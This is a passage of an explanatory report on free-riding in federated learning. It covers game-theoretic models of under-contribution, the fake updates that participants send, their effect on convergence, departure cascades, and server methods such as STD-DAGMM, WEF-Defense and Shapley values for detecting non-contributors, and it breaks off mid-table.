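Karimireddy and colleagues apply the result to a law that makes self-driving car companies share their data. Each company would drive less, until it was training on almost the same amount of data as before, so the cars would be no safer. A server can avoid this by making the accuracy of the model each participant receives depend on what that participant sent. A later section works through this with the same ten participants.

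### Tasks too costly for anyone alone

Training alone is worthwhile only if $a_{\text{opt}} - 3(kc)^{1/3}$ is positive. A participant therefore collects nothing when

$$c > \frac{a_{\text{opt}}^3}{27k}$$

The paper by Karimireddy and colleagues gives the cost limit as $a_{\text{opt}}^3/3k$, but its utility formula leads to $a_{\text{opt}}^3/27k$, which is nine times lower. With $k = 1$ and $a_{\text{opt}} = 0.95$, the correct limit is 0.032 and the printed one is 0.286. At a cost of 0.1, between the two, a participant that collected $m^*$ records would have a utility of −0.44.

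Sharing the model does not lead participants to collect data for such tasks. Suppose $k$ is 64,000 and each record still costs 0.000001. A participant working alone would have to collect 400,000 records, at a cost of 0.4, for a model with an accuracy of 0.15. It would lose 0.25, so it collects none. Yet if ten participants split the cost of collecting 1.86 million records, each would bear a cost of 0.19 and get a model with an accuracy of 0.58.

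Giving everyone the same model reduces contributions because each participant does better by leaving the work to the others. If nine of the ten participants supplied their shares, another record would be worth only about 12% of its cost to the tenth, so the tenth would add none. The same is true for the others, and the total shrinks until another record is worth what it costs. For the participant with the lowest cost, that happens at 400,000 records. The others have higher costs and have already stopped by then, so this participant would have to supply all 400,000 itself. It would lose 0.25 by doing so, so it contributes nothing either.

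This argument requires one participant to have lower costs than the rest. Karimireddy and colleagues state that collecting nothing is the only equilibrium, but there is another if all ten participants have exactly the same costs. Each could collect 40,000 records at a cost of 0.04 and receive a model with an accuracy of 0.15. A participant that pulled out would save 0.04, but its accuracy would fall to 0.107, leaving it slightly worse off. Any difference in costs destroys this equilibrium, and it still leaves the group far from the 0.58 it could reach.

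### Which assumptions matter

The prediction that the group collects no more than one participant would alone depends heavily on every record costing the same. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, point out that a participant's later records may be more expensive to collect than earlier ones. Suppose the cost rises with the square of the number of records, at a rate that still makes a lone participant stop at 10,000. Ten participants with a shared model then collect 2,510 records each, or 25,100 in total, because it would be expensive for any one of them to collect all the records. This is still less than the group's best total of 63,100, but everyone contributes and the model is better than one participant would train alone.

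Participants may also have usable records before they join. Suppose ten hospitals each have 2,000 usable records and, working alone, would each prepare 8,000 more. Once they share a model, they have 20,000 records between them, which is more than the 10,000 each would have wanted alone, so none of them prepares any more. The hospitals are free-riding by not preparing new records, which is hard to notice because they all send real updates.

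The theorem holds for any accuracy curve on which extra records help less and less, but how much the group loses depends on the curve's shape. The figure of 46,400 depends on the square root in the formula, which Karimireddy and colleagues simplified from a theoretical guarantee of minimum accuracy. If the gap to the best accuracy shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{\alpha}$ instead, the group's best total is $n^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ times what one participant would collect. For ten participants, that is 3.2 times when $\alpha$ is 1 and 8.1 times when $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the shortfall is greatest on tasks where accuracy improves slowly. The game also assumes that everyone knows the curve, but a hospital can rarely tell in advance how much another 1,000 records will help.

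Each participant in the game chooses once, considers only its own interests, and can neither pay nor punish the others. A later section considers payments and repeated interactions. Goodwill might also increase contributions, although Karimireddy and colleagues cite research suggesting that people contribute less when they merely suspect others of free-riding.

The last assumption is that participants always benefit from more accuracy. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021), in *One for One, or All for All*, suppose instead that each participant needs a set accuracy and gains nothing by exceeding it. In a stable equilibrium, every participant reaches its target and none could do so with fewer records of its own. If the participants' data are alike, free-riding then doesn't increase the number of records the group must collect. Ten participants that each need an accuracy of 0.93 need 10,000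 records between them, and in a stable equilibrium they collect exactly that many, though they may split the work unfairly.

Procaccia and colleagues also use targets, and argue that a target can stand in for a smoother preference because a participant that weighs accuracy against cost has to stop somewhere, and behaves as if that point were its target. This holds for a participant's own choice, but it ignores the value that the others would get from a better model. That value is why the group's best total was 46,400 and not 10,000.

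### When participants' data differ

The examples so far assume that a record is equally useful whoever collected it. Procaccia and colleagues tested this on images of handwriting from two writers and on the lines of Shakespeare's Hamlet and Iago. They varied the share of training data from each source while keeping the total fixed. The model did better on a participant's test data as the share from that participant's own data grew. The test covered only a few pairings, but it supports the common-sense view that other people's records are an imperfect substitute for one's own.

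Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, represent this with a weight for each pair of participants. If the weight is 0.5, a partner's record is worth half as much to a participant as one of its own. The table below applies such weights to the ten participants in the earlier example:

| Value of a partner's record | Records each collects | Total | Group's best total | Accuracy at the group's best |
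|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 46,400 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 1,820 | 18,200 | 56,700 | 0.939 |
| 0.1 | 5,260 | 52,600 | 80,700 | 0.934 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.930 |

As the data become less alike, participants can rely less on each other, so they collect more. The shortfall also shrinks, from a factor of 4.6 in the first row to 1.5 in the third. But the participants' accuracy is 0.93 in every row, because each of them stops collecting once its own records and its partners' records are together as useful as 10,000 of its own. Sharing still saves them money without making their models more accurate, and it saves less as their data diverge.

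#### One participant whose data help everyone

The table assumes that all participants are equally useful to each other. Free-riding can do more harm when one participant is much more useful to the group than the others. Blum and colleagues study a simple case in which a participant's benefit is a weighted sum of everyone's records. Suppose a general hospital joins 100 specialist clinics whose records are no use to one another. To each clinic, a hospital record is worth a tenth of one of its own, and a clinic record is worth the same fraction to the hospital. Every participant needs the equivalent of 1,000 of its own records.

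The group could meet everyone's needs with the fewest records if the hospital collected 10,000, which are as useful to each clinic as 1,000 of its own, and the clinics collected none. But the hospital needs only 1,000 for itself, so it would cut back. In the only stable equilibrium, each clinic collects 1,000 records and the hospital collects none, because the clinics' records are already as useful to it as 10,000 of its own. The group collects 100,000 records instead of 10,000.

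Blum and colleagues prove that the best stable equilibrium can be worse than the group's optimum by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of participants, as it does here. They also prove that the best stable equilibrium in this kind of game always has a core of participants who together contribute the least data that meets their own needs, while everyone else contributes nothing. In this example, the clinics are the core, and the hospital, whose data would help the most participants, is the free-rider.

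In experiments, federated averaging produced models with which many participants would have preferred to cut their contributions to between 1% and 25% of their original level. A method that changes the participants' weights during training came closer to an equilibrium, but some participants still had reason to contribute less.

#### Good and bad equilibria

When participants have different kinds of data, a group can also have several equilibria, some much worse than others. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, Alice and Bob both need a model that can handle two kinds of record, and each wants at least a 95% chance that the pool contains both. The first kind makes up 98% of Alice's records, and the second makes up 98% of Bob's. If each contributes one record, the chance is 96%. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs to contribute 149 records to reach 95%, because so few of hers are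 of the second kind. Both outcomes are equilibria. In the second, Bob meets his target without contributing, and Alice would miss hers if she contributed less.

Here Alice and Bob could agree on the good equilibrium, and neither would want to break the agreement. That isn't always possible. Procaccia and colleagues construct a second case in which some of Bob's records would spare Alice a lot of work but are useless to him, so he contributes nothing in any equilibrium. They prove that the ratio of total records in the best equilibrium to the group's optimum has no upper limit, though it grows very slowly. In their construction, with 95% confidence, the best equilibrium takes about 1.8 times as many records as the optimum even when the permitted error is one in a million.

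Agreeing on the optimum is also hard because the optimum is hard to find. Procaccia and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to check whether a given number of records is enough, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. In tests on the handwriting data, their faster approximate method called for 1.7 to 4.2 times as many records as the true optimum.

#### When no choice is stable

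Some groups have no stable set of choices. Blum and colleagues prove that a stable equilibrium exists under two main conditions: a participant's own records must always help it by at least some minimum amount, and nobody else's records may help it by more than some maximum. Participants must also be able to adjust their contributions smoothly, so the guarantee can fail when they can contribute only whole records.

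Procaccia and colleagues give an example with three participants, A, B and C. Each needs at least a one-in-three chance that the pool contains a particular kind of record. A participant's own record is the right kind two thirds of the time, and a record from the next participant (B for A, C for B, A for C) is the right kind one third of the time, so either is enough. A therefore contributes only if B doesn't, B only if C doesn't, and C only if A doesn't. If A contributes, C stops, so B has to start, and then A wants to stop. If A doesn't contribute, C has to, so B stops, and then A wants to start.

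An equilibrium does exist if the participants choose at random whether to contribute. If contributing a record lowers a participant's utility by 0.1 and reaching the target raises it by 1, each contributes with a probability of 0.9. Their average utility is then 0.9, the same as if each trained alone. If two of the three always contributed, everyone would reach the target and total utility would be 2.8 instead of 2.7, but one of the two would always be better off stopping.

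#### Leaving instead of free-riding

Participants whose data differ may also decide not to join. *Model-sharing Games* (2020) studies participants that already have their data and choose only whom to train with. When each group trains one common model and all participants have the same small number of records, the only stable arrangement, meaning one that no set of participants would abandon, is for everyone to train together. When all have many records, the only stable arrangement is for everyone to train alone, because a participant with plenty of data gains little from the others' records and the common model fits its data less well than its own model does. Letting participants adapt the shared model to their own data can keep the whole group together.

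Alkarmi and colleagues add that some data are harmful. For example, records collected under one hospital's clinical protocols may bias a model that another hospital uses. The first hospital would then help the group by withholding those records.

If participants can't judge the quality of each other's data, collaboration can collapse. Under its assumptions, *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* proves that in any equilibrium where participants don't randomize their choices, either nobody is willing to collaborate or only the owner of the worst data is. The owner of the best data has the most to lose from pooling it with worse data, so they leave first. That lowers the average quality, which gives the next-best owner a reason to leave.

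### Simulated participants that drop to zero

In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026) let participants change their contributions during training. In each round, every participant trains on some of its images of handwritten digits, then adjusts the number for the next round to raise its own utility. Two of the simulated games had five participants with between 6,000 and 18,000 images each.

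In one game, benefits rose in a straight line with the total number of images, so one participant's images didn't change what another's were worth. Three participants reached their limits within about 1,000 rounds and the other two fell to zero. Those two dropped out because the burden of using their own images outweighed the benefit, and they would have used none if they had trained alone. In Karimireddy and colleagues' game, by contrast, participants free-ride because others have already supplied enough.

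In another game, each extra image helped less than the one before, and each participant's cost was the sum of the others' benefits, as if all five were fierce competitors. Three participants' contributions fell to zero by about round 1,400, and the other two rose to their limits. This doesn't fit the formula from Maleki and colleagues, under which a participant should keep contributing only if it gains more from another image than the other four do combined. Two participants can't both meet that condition, so at most one should have stayed at its limit.

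In a third version, which added a small term to guarantee a single equilibrium, participants settled at different contribution levels, some higher and some lower than where they started. In all three games, participants' choices followed from assumed formulas for costs and benefits and did not depend on the trained model's accuracy. The simulations therefore test whether training still works while participants adjust their contributions, but provide little evidence of how much real organisations would hold back.

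## How do participants fake a contribution, and what harm does it do?

A participant that stops training can make a fake update from the shared models it has already received. Most fakes slow training without ruining it, so the free-rider usually ends up with a usable model. The other participants need extra rounds of training, and they lose whatever the free-rider's records would have added.

### Kinds of fake update

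Lin and colleagues asked what a participant with no suitable data could send. They argue that training on unrelated data is a poor option, because a server with a few test records of its own would detect that the result performs badly. The free-rider does better by working from the numbers the server sends out. The table shows the options for clinic C from the first section's example in the second round, when the shared weight has just moved from 1.0 to 2.7.

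| What clinic C does | Weight C sends | New shared weight |
|---|---|---|
| Trains honestly | 5.85 | 3.55 |
| Returns the model unchanged | 2.70 | 2.92 |
| Adds a random value, here +0.3 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| Repeats the last change in the shared model | 4.40 | 3.26 |
| Repeats the last change and adds noise, here −0.1 | 4.30 | 3.24 |
| Copies clinic A's update | 2.85 | 2.95 |

Returning the unchanged model is the easiest fake to catch, since the server only has to compare the returned weights with the ones it sent out. Random values avoid an exact match, but they are unrelated to the direction in which honest training moves the weights.

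Repeating the last change is more convincing, because that change is the average of everyone's updates from the round before. After the first few rounds the shared model changes slowly, so Lin and colleagues expect such an update to pass any test that looks for a drop in accuracy. If several free-riders do this, they all send the same update unless they each add a little noise. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) describes a variant for servers that also ask for a record of how the weights moved during local training. The free-rider splits the repeated change into as many small steps as honest training would take, and adds noise at each step.

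Copying another participant's update is harder, because in ordinary federated averaging each participant sees only the shared model. The free-rider would need an accomplice, or a network in which participants exchange updates directly. If clinic C copies clinic A, A's records get a weight of 0.8 in the average instead of 0.6. One organisation can get a similar effect by registering under several names and sending nearly identical updates from each. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list this as a Sybil attack.

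A participant can also train honestly at first and then switch to any of these fakes. Nakamura calls this participant a "dynamic free-rider" and suggests that a tighter budget, new priorities, privacy concerns or a change in competition could cause the switch. The effect of the early training fades after the switch. Suppose clinic C trains honestly for five rounds and then returns the model unchanged. After those five rounds the shared weight is 4.29, close to the 4.4 that best fits all three clinics' records. It then drifts towards 3.25, which best fits the records of A and B alone, and reaches 3.33 after five more rounds.

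### Why training still converges

Fraboni and colleagues gave the first mathematical account of what free-riders do to federated averaging. Let $q$ be the free-riders' share of all declared records, and let $h_t$ be the weighted average of what the honest participants send back. If the free-riders return the model unchanged, the new shared weight is

$$w_{t+1} = (1-q)\,h_t + q\,w_t = w_t + (1-q)(h_t - w_t)$$

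The second form shows that plain free-riders scale every step by $1-q$ without changing its direction. A server would get the same result by taking smaller steps.

To follow this over many rounds, Fraboni and colleagues assume that each honest participant's loss is bowl-shaped near its own best weight. Local training then leaves a fraction $\eta_j$ of participant $j$'s distance from that weight, plus some random error, because training uses random batches of records. They compare the shared model with the one that the honest participants would have trained without the free-riders. Any gap between the two shrinks each round by the factor

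$$r = q + \sum_{j\ \text{honest}} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\eta_j$$

This is always below 1 if at least one participant is honest, so old disturbances die out. Fraboni and colleagues prove that the gap, averaged over all the random errors, converges to zero if honest training would converge on its own. They extend the result to FedProx, a version of federated averaging that discourages participants from moving far from the shared model.

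The free-riders therefore don't change where training ends up, but they can greatly delay it. Suppose that honest training halves the error each round, so that $r = q + (1-q)/2$. The table starts with five honest participants and adds free-riders that each declare as many records as an honest participant:

| Free-riders | Share $q$ | Error multiplied each round by | Rounds to cut the error to 1% | Error left after 20 rounds |
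|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 7 | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 9 | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 17 | 0.3% |
| 45 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 90 | 36% |

With 45 free-riders, the honest participants train for 90 rounds instead of 7, which is about 13 times the work. But each extra free-rider adds only about two rounds, so no single free-rider has much reason to fear spoiling the model and stop.

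A free-rider that repeats the last change to the shared model does no more damage than one that returns the model unchanged. It pushes the model further in the direction it was already moving, an effect called momentum that engineers create on purpose. In the same example, the error overshoots and swings back, but its size is multiplied on average by $\sqrt{q}$ each round. That factor is 0.71 when free-riders hold half the weight and 0.95 when they hold 90%, compared with 0.75 and 0.95 when they return the model unchanged.

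### How much noise free-riders add

A disguised free-rider sends the received weight plus random noise. Fraboni and colleagues prove that training still converges in expectation, because the noise averages out to zero over many rounds. In any one run, though, the noise keeps knocking the shared model off course. If a single free-rider adds noise with a standard deviation of $\varphi$ each round, the long-run variance of the shared weight increases by

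$$\frac{q^2\varphi^2}{1-r^2}$$

A free-rider that claims to have more data increases the numerator of this fraction because its noise gets more weight in the average. It also reduces the denominator because the honest participants correct the errors more slowly.

Free-riders that return the model unchanged shorten each step, which also damps the random errors from honest training. Fraboni and colleagues conclude instead that the variance grows with the amount of data that free-riders declare, even when free-riders add no noise. This part of the proof seems to be wrong, because it uses the formula for an infinite series outside the range where the series converges, and the recurrence itself gives the opposite result. Their own experiments fit the recurrence, since the loss had smaller spikes with free-riders than without them.

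The next table shows the long-run standard deviation of the shared weight in the example with five honest participants, if each one's training has a random error of 1:

| Free-riders' share of declared records | Free-riders add no noise | Several free-riders each add noise of 1 | One free-rider holds the whole share and adds noise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | – | – |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
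| 90% | 0.14 | 0.45 | 2.89 |

Noise from 45 free-riders mostly cancels out, so the shared weight is at least as steady as it would be without them. But a single free-rider that declares as much data as all 45 combined makes it more than five times as unsteady. The server can prevent this by counting every participant equally, as Nakamura does.

Free-riders can also let their noise fade as training goes on, as the random errors in honest training often do. Fraboni and colleagues prove that if both fade to zero, the variance does too. If the noise stays constant, the shared model keeps moving around its target however long training lasts.

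### What the experiments measured

Fraboni and colleagues tested their theory with five honest participants and 1, 5 or 45 free-riders. They used three tasks:

- recognizing handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with 600 training images per honest participant and a simple linear classifier;
- classifying small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with 10,000 training images each;
- predicting the next character in Shakespeare's works, with about 6,400 samples each.

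The experiments used iid and non-iid versions of the digits. Each free-rider declared as many records as the average honest participant. Some free-riders returned the model unchanged, while others added noise that faded over time. Those that added noise set its initial size by measuring how much the shared model had changed in the first round, and in some runs they tripled that size. For comparison, Fraboni and colleagues also trained the model 30 times without free-riders, from different starting weights.

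On the Shakespeare task, final accuracy stayed within the range of those 30 runs, regardless of how many free-riders there were or how much noise they added. The loss, however, fell slightly more slowly than usual when free-riders accounted for up to half of the declared data, though it still converged in the planned number of rounds. At 90%, it fell too slowly to converge in any reasonable number of rounds. The other tasks and FedProx gave similar results.

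Accuracy stayed at 90% because it reached its final level early in training, and lowering the loss further did not improve the predictions. The same delay would do more harm on a task where accuracy keeps improving for longer, or in a project that can run only a few rounds.

This good result also depends on the experiment's design. The free-riders joined five honest participants who were always present, so the amount of real data never changed. But when an existing member of a project starts free-riding, the group loses that member's data.

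### Why other papers report damage

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, who surveyed the research on attacks, describe free-riding as more harmful. They write that sending random noise undermines the model's accuracy, while repeating the last change still lets the model converge. They add that even returning the model unchanged can degrade performance, but they do not say how large the losses are.

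These claims are compatible with Fraboni and colleagues' results because the damage depends on the conditions. Constant or large noise leaves a lasting error, whereas the noise they studied faded. A free-rider has more influence in a small group. If all participants declare the same amount of data, one free-rider has a third of the weight among three participants and 1% among a hundred. A delay in training also shows up as lower accuracy if the project stops after a fixed number of rounds.

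The effect of lost data depends mostly on whether the data are iid. In the previous section's example, ten participants each have 10,000 records, and accuracy can reach 0.95. If three of them stop contributing, the pool falls from 100,000 records to 70,000, but accuracy falls only from 0.944 to 0.942, because the remaining records resemble the missing ones. In the example of the three clinics, clinic C's records are very different from the others'. When C free-rides, the shared weight ends at 3.25 instead of 4.4. Clinic C suffers most, because the weight that best fits its patients is 9.

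Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, measured something close to this with 30 participants that trained a model to recognize items of clothing. In one version, 30% of the participants trained only on the five types of clothing in the public test and left out the other five. Accuracy on the omitted types fell from 89.8% to 86.2%. Accuracy over all ten types rose slightly, from 87.7% to 88.8%, so the model would have appeared to improve if the server had checked only the overall figure.

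Kim and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which every participant also clipped its updates and added noise for privacy. Without noise, the participants that neglected half the types lowered accuracy on those types by 5.4 percentage points. At the highest noise level, they lowered it by 6.3 points, from 84.4% to 78.1%. These participants did train, and they were aiming for a high score rather than less work, so they are only indirect evidence about free-riding. But the experiments show that a minority can harm the shared model by leaving out part of the data, even when most participants train on all of it.

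Free-riders may make up more than half of the group. Nakamura assumes they never do, because a majority would probably stop the model from improving and so defeat their own purpose. But on Fraboni and colleagues' tasks, free-riders with 90% of the weight still received a model with nearly normal accuracy. Free-riders also decide separately, and each one slows the model's improvement so little that they can become a majority even if none of them wants that.

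### A model in the wrong hands

Free-riders get a valuable model without contributing to it. Fraboni and colleagues note that the owners of a model trained on rare data, such as data for breast cancer or drug discovery, may prefer to sell predictions through an online service, which keeps the weights secret and can limit how many queries each customer makes. Neither protection applies in federated averaging, because every participant receives the weights.

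A group that checks only the format of the updates gives its model to anyone who can join. A competitor with no data could join, return fake updates and leave with the finished model. The honest participants may not notice the loss, since their own copies work as well as before.

Free-riding can also harm patients and customers, because the model's weights may reveal information about the training records. Fraboni and colleagues mention model inversion, an attack that uses a model to work out characteristics of the people in its training data. A free-rider can query its copy of the model as often as it likes.

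### When honest participants leave

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that honest participants may lose motivation to take part if they think the collaboration is unfair. Losing one hospital can do lasting damage if few others treat similar patients. It can also make the shared model less valuable to those who remain, which gives them a reason to leave too.

Kim and colleagues analyse such chains of departures. In their model, each participant has its own threshold, which reflects its costs, its privacy concerns and what else it could do with its time. It takes part in the next round if the expected gain from taking part is at least as high as this threshold. The gain depends on $x_t$, the share of participants that took part in the last round, partly because more participants usually produce a better model. The share in the next round is therefore a function of the share in this one:

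$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t; \pi)$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the project's rules on testing, rewards and audits. Participation is steady when $F$ returns the same share it was given. Some steady levels are stable, meaning participation returns to them after a small disturbance. A tipping point is an unstable steady level between two stable ones. Participation recovers if it stays above the tipping point, but slides to the lower stable level if it drops below. Kim and colleagues call this slide a "domino exit".

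Suppose each of ten hospitals contributes only if enough of them contributed in the last round. Two will contribute as long as anyone did. Two need at least five contributors, two need six, two need seven, one needs eight and one needs nine.

| Contributors in this round | Contributors in the next round |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 |
| 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 |

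The tipping point is six contributing hospitals. If a computer failure keeps three of the ten out for a round, seven contribute, and the number then rises to eight, nine and ten. If it keeps five out, five contribute, then four, then two, and participation never recovers.

Free-riders are more dangerous than a computer failure because they don't start contributing again. Suppose the two hospitals that would have contributed in almost any case start free-riding, and the others find out. Eight hospitals are still contributing, but one of them needs nine contributors to stay, so it leaves. The hospital that needs eight then leaves, followed by the two that need seven. The last four also leave because they need at least five. If the two hospitals that need eight and nine free-ride instead, nobody leaves, because none of the others needs more than seven. The harm therefore depends on which hospitals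 free-ride as well as on how many.

If nobody in the group can detect free-riding, the honest hospitals would react only once the model got worse. The chain might then start later, or not at all if the remaining data are good enough.

Kim and colleagues prove that a group cannot have a tipping point if there is a number $L$ below 1 such that, for any two levels of participation $x$ and $y$,

$$|F(x;\pi) - F(y;\pi)| \le L\,|x - y|$$

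Participation returns to a single steady level from any starting point if a difference in participation in one round always leads to a smaller difference in the next. The hospitals fail this test because a fall from six contributors to five in one round reduces the number in the next from six to four. Groups that meet the condition have no tipping point, but neither do some groups that fail it. Kim and colleagues suggest getting closer to the condition with rules that react less sharply to short-term changes, such as publishing scores later or in less detail.

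The condition doesn't guarantee that many participants stay, because the single level at which participation settles may be low. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, 30% of participants sought a good score without improving the model. Average participation fell from 95% to 64% and settled there, while a measure of the group's total benefit fell from 0.95 to 0.33.

Each simulated participant was either honest or dishonest and never changed strategy. Kim and colleagues therefore present their thresholds as qualitative descriptions, not predictions. The equation also describes the average behaviour of a large population, whereas a cross-silo project may have only a few members, so one departure can change participation substantially.

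Kim and colleagues recommend that the server switch to stricter rules, until participation recovers, when three warning signs appear together: participation falls over several rounds, it swings more from round to round, and suspicious incidents seem to be connected. They prove that this can keep a group above its tipping point if participation under the stricter rules settles at or above that level. The proof also assumes that the server knows the tipping point, and a project may have to come close to collapse to find it.

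## Can the server tell who is not contributing?

A server can inspect updates for signs of real training, measure how much each participant improves the shared model, or set tests and audits. In simulations, servers using these methods have caught most participants that send fake updates, but they have also flagged honest ones. They are much worse at detecting participants that train on only some of their records.

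### Spotting unusual updates

The simplest check is to compare the updates and flag the odd ones, but an update can contain millions of numbers, so the server needs a way to judge which are odd. Lin and colleagues first tried an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. After training on all the updates, it should rebuild typical ones well and odd ones badly. But when a free-rider sent random values between −0.0001 and 0.0001, the autoencoder rebuilt this fake update more accurately than any honest one, probably because numbers so close to zero are easy to reproduce.

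With STD-DAGMM, the server compresses and rebuilds each update. It records the compressed version, how much the rebuilt update differs from the original in distance and direction, and the standard deviation of the original's values. It then fits a mixture of bell curves to these measurements and gives each update an "energy" score, which is higher for less typical updates.

When the server applies only part of the average change each round, a free-rider that repeats the last change in the shared model sends an update that points in a plausible direction but is too small. Without the standard deviation, the method missed such free-riders early in training.

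Lin and colleagues tested STD-DAGMM with 100 participants that trained a small network on handwritten digits. A single free-rider had the highest energy whether it sent random values, repeated the last change, or repeated it with added noise, and many different cut-offs would have caught it without false alarms. With 20 free-riders that added noise, the energies of free-riders and honest participants overlapped, so no cut-off separated them. Lin and colleagues did not fix a cut-off, so they report no single detection rate.

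Free-riders were easier to catch when participants joined only some rounds, chosen at random. A free-rider then had to work from two shared models several rounds apart, and these differed by much more than one round of honest training would change a model.

Nakamura tested STD-DAGMM again on other data, with mixed results. He used the F1 score, which combines the share of accusations that are right (precision) with the share of free-riders caught (recall) and equals 1 if the server makes no mistakes. On census records, STD-DAGMM scored 0.97 against a free-rider that added noise to the received model, but 0.08 against one that repeated the last change. Nakamura had trained the detector on honest updates and then redistributed the data, so the honest participants in the test differed from those in training. Real participants' data also change over time.

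### Patterns left by training

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, ask participants for more than the finished update. In real training, some weights change a lot at almost every step while others hardly move, and a free-rider that invents only the end result doesn't know this pattern. Each participant therefore keeps a count for every weight in the network's second-to-last layer. At each step, it adds one to the count of every weight that changed by more than the average. A layer with four weights might give these counts after three steps:

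| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in step 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Change in step 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Change in step 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Honest counts** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | |
| Change invented in one go | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Fake counts** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | |

A free-rider has no separate steps to count, so it gives each weight either the maximum count or zero. If it returns the model unchanged, every count is zero.

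The method is called WEF-Defense, after "weight evolving frequency". The server compares the participants' counts by distance, direction and average size. For each measure, it calculates how far each participant is from the group's average, as a share of everyone's deviations, then adds the three shares. It flags every participant whose total is within 0.05 of the highest.

Chen and colleagues tested this on five datasets, including photographs, traffic signs and bank records, with ten participants, of whom one, three, five or nine were free-riders. In every setting, the server took one round to identify free-riders that sent random values or added noise, and three rounds to identify those that repeated the last change. Training took about 24% longer on average.

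However, the rule is seriously flawed because the participant with the highest total is always within 0.05 of the highest total. The server therefore accuses at least one participant every round, even if all ten are honest. The success with nine free-riders out of ten is also hard to explain from the published rule. That rule flags participants that differ from the average, and in that group the honest participant differs the most.

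### Participants that stop training midway

WEF-Defense adds up the counts from all rounds, so if a participant trains honestly at first, its early counts hide its later fakes. Nakamura simulated ten participants that trained honestly for two rounds, after which three began free-riding. On handwritten digits, WEF-Defense had an F1 score of only about 0.2 against free-riders that repeated the last change. When the data were iid, using only the current round's counts raised the score from 0.31 to 0.93 against free-riders that added noise to the received model. It did not help against those that repeated the last change.

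In Nakamura's remedy, the server keeps a copy of every shared model it has sent out and uses these to compute the counts that a free-rider repeating the last change would submit. Each round, it gives every participant one score for resemblance to this simulated fake and another for difference from the group, as in WEF-Defense. It then divides the participants into two clusters by these scores. If the clusters are not clearly separate, it accuses nobody. Otherwise, it accuses everyone in the cluster further from the typical participant if at least half of that cluster's members exceed a cut-off on either score.

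In the main test, one of ten participants stopped training from the third round on. Nakamura tried five ways of faking contributions on four datasets, with iid and non-iid data, and the average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 combinations. In further tests with non-iid data and the most elaborate fake, the server caught the free-rider in every round. When it flagged a participant, it was right 96% of the time on photographs and 91% on census records. The method also worked with up to four free-riders in ten and with groups of 5 to 50.

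False alarms were more common when there were no free-riders. The server then wrongly accused 8.8% of participants on census records and 9.7% on photographs, or nearly one of the ten in an average round. These rates are more relevant to a project where free-riding is rare. The mistakes did little harm in Nakamura's tests, because the server only left the accused participant's update out of that round's average and still sent that participant the shared model. Accuracy stayed within 1.1 percentage points of ordinary training.

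The method is unsuited to cross-device training because the server compares every pair of participants. Ten hospitals make 45 pairs, while 10,000 phones make about 50 million. All participants must also train networks with the same second-to-last layer.

### Free-riders that work together

In *A correlation analysis-based federated learning framework for defending against collusion-free-riding attacks*, Xue, Zhong and colleagues (2025) propose a defence against free-riders who cooperate with each other. It uses correlation, which is 1 for two updates that rise and fall together perfectly and 0 for unrelated ones.

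Correlation can reveal that free-riders have all repeated the last change, even if each has added noise to hide it. Suppose the values in the repeated change have a standard deviation of $s$, and two free-riders each add their own random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The correlation between their updates is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If two free-riders send the same change with independent noise added, the correlation between their updates is 0.5 when the noise is as large as the change and 0.1 when it is three times as large. Free-riders that cooperate can lower the correlation further by using opposite noise, with one adding what the other subtracts. The correlation is then $(s^2 - \sigma^2)/(s^2 + \sigma^2)$, where $s$ is the size of the change and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and it falls to zero when the two are equal. If both updates count equally, the noise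 also cancels out in the average, so it does not harm the shared model.

A server that checks for correlated updates also has to allow for honest participants with iid data, whose updates resemble each other because the participants are learning the same thing.

### Evidence of real data

*FRIDA* (2024) uses two privacy attacks, membership inference and property inference, to detect free-riders. Membership inference works out whether a particular record was in the training data, and property inference works out general facts about the data. If an update shows no trace of any records, the participant may not have used any. But an honest participant that adds enough noise to protect its patients will also leave no trace.

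Inspecting updates in these ways can show whether a participant trained, but reveals little about how much data it used. A participant that trains on 5,000 of its 20,000 records sends a genuine update and genuine counts. To notice the missing records, the server has to measure what the participant adds to the shared model.

### The Shapley value

Let $v(S)$ be the score of a model trained by the group $S$, and $n$ the number of participants. The Shapley value of participant $i$, its added value averaged over all orders of joining, is

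$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds when it joins the group $S$, and the fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose participants A and B each score 60 alone and 80 together, and C adds nothing:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
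| A, B, C | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 20 | 0 |
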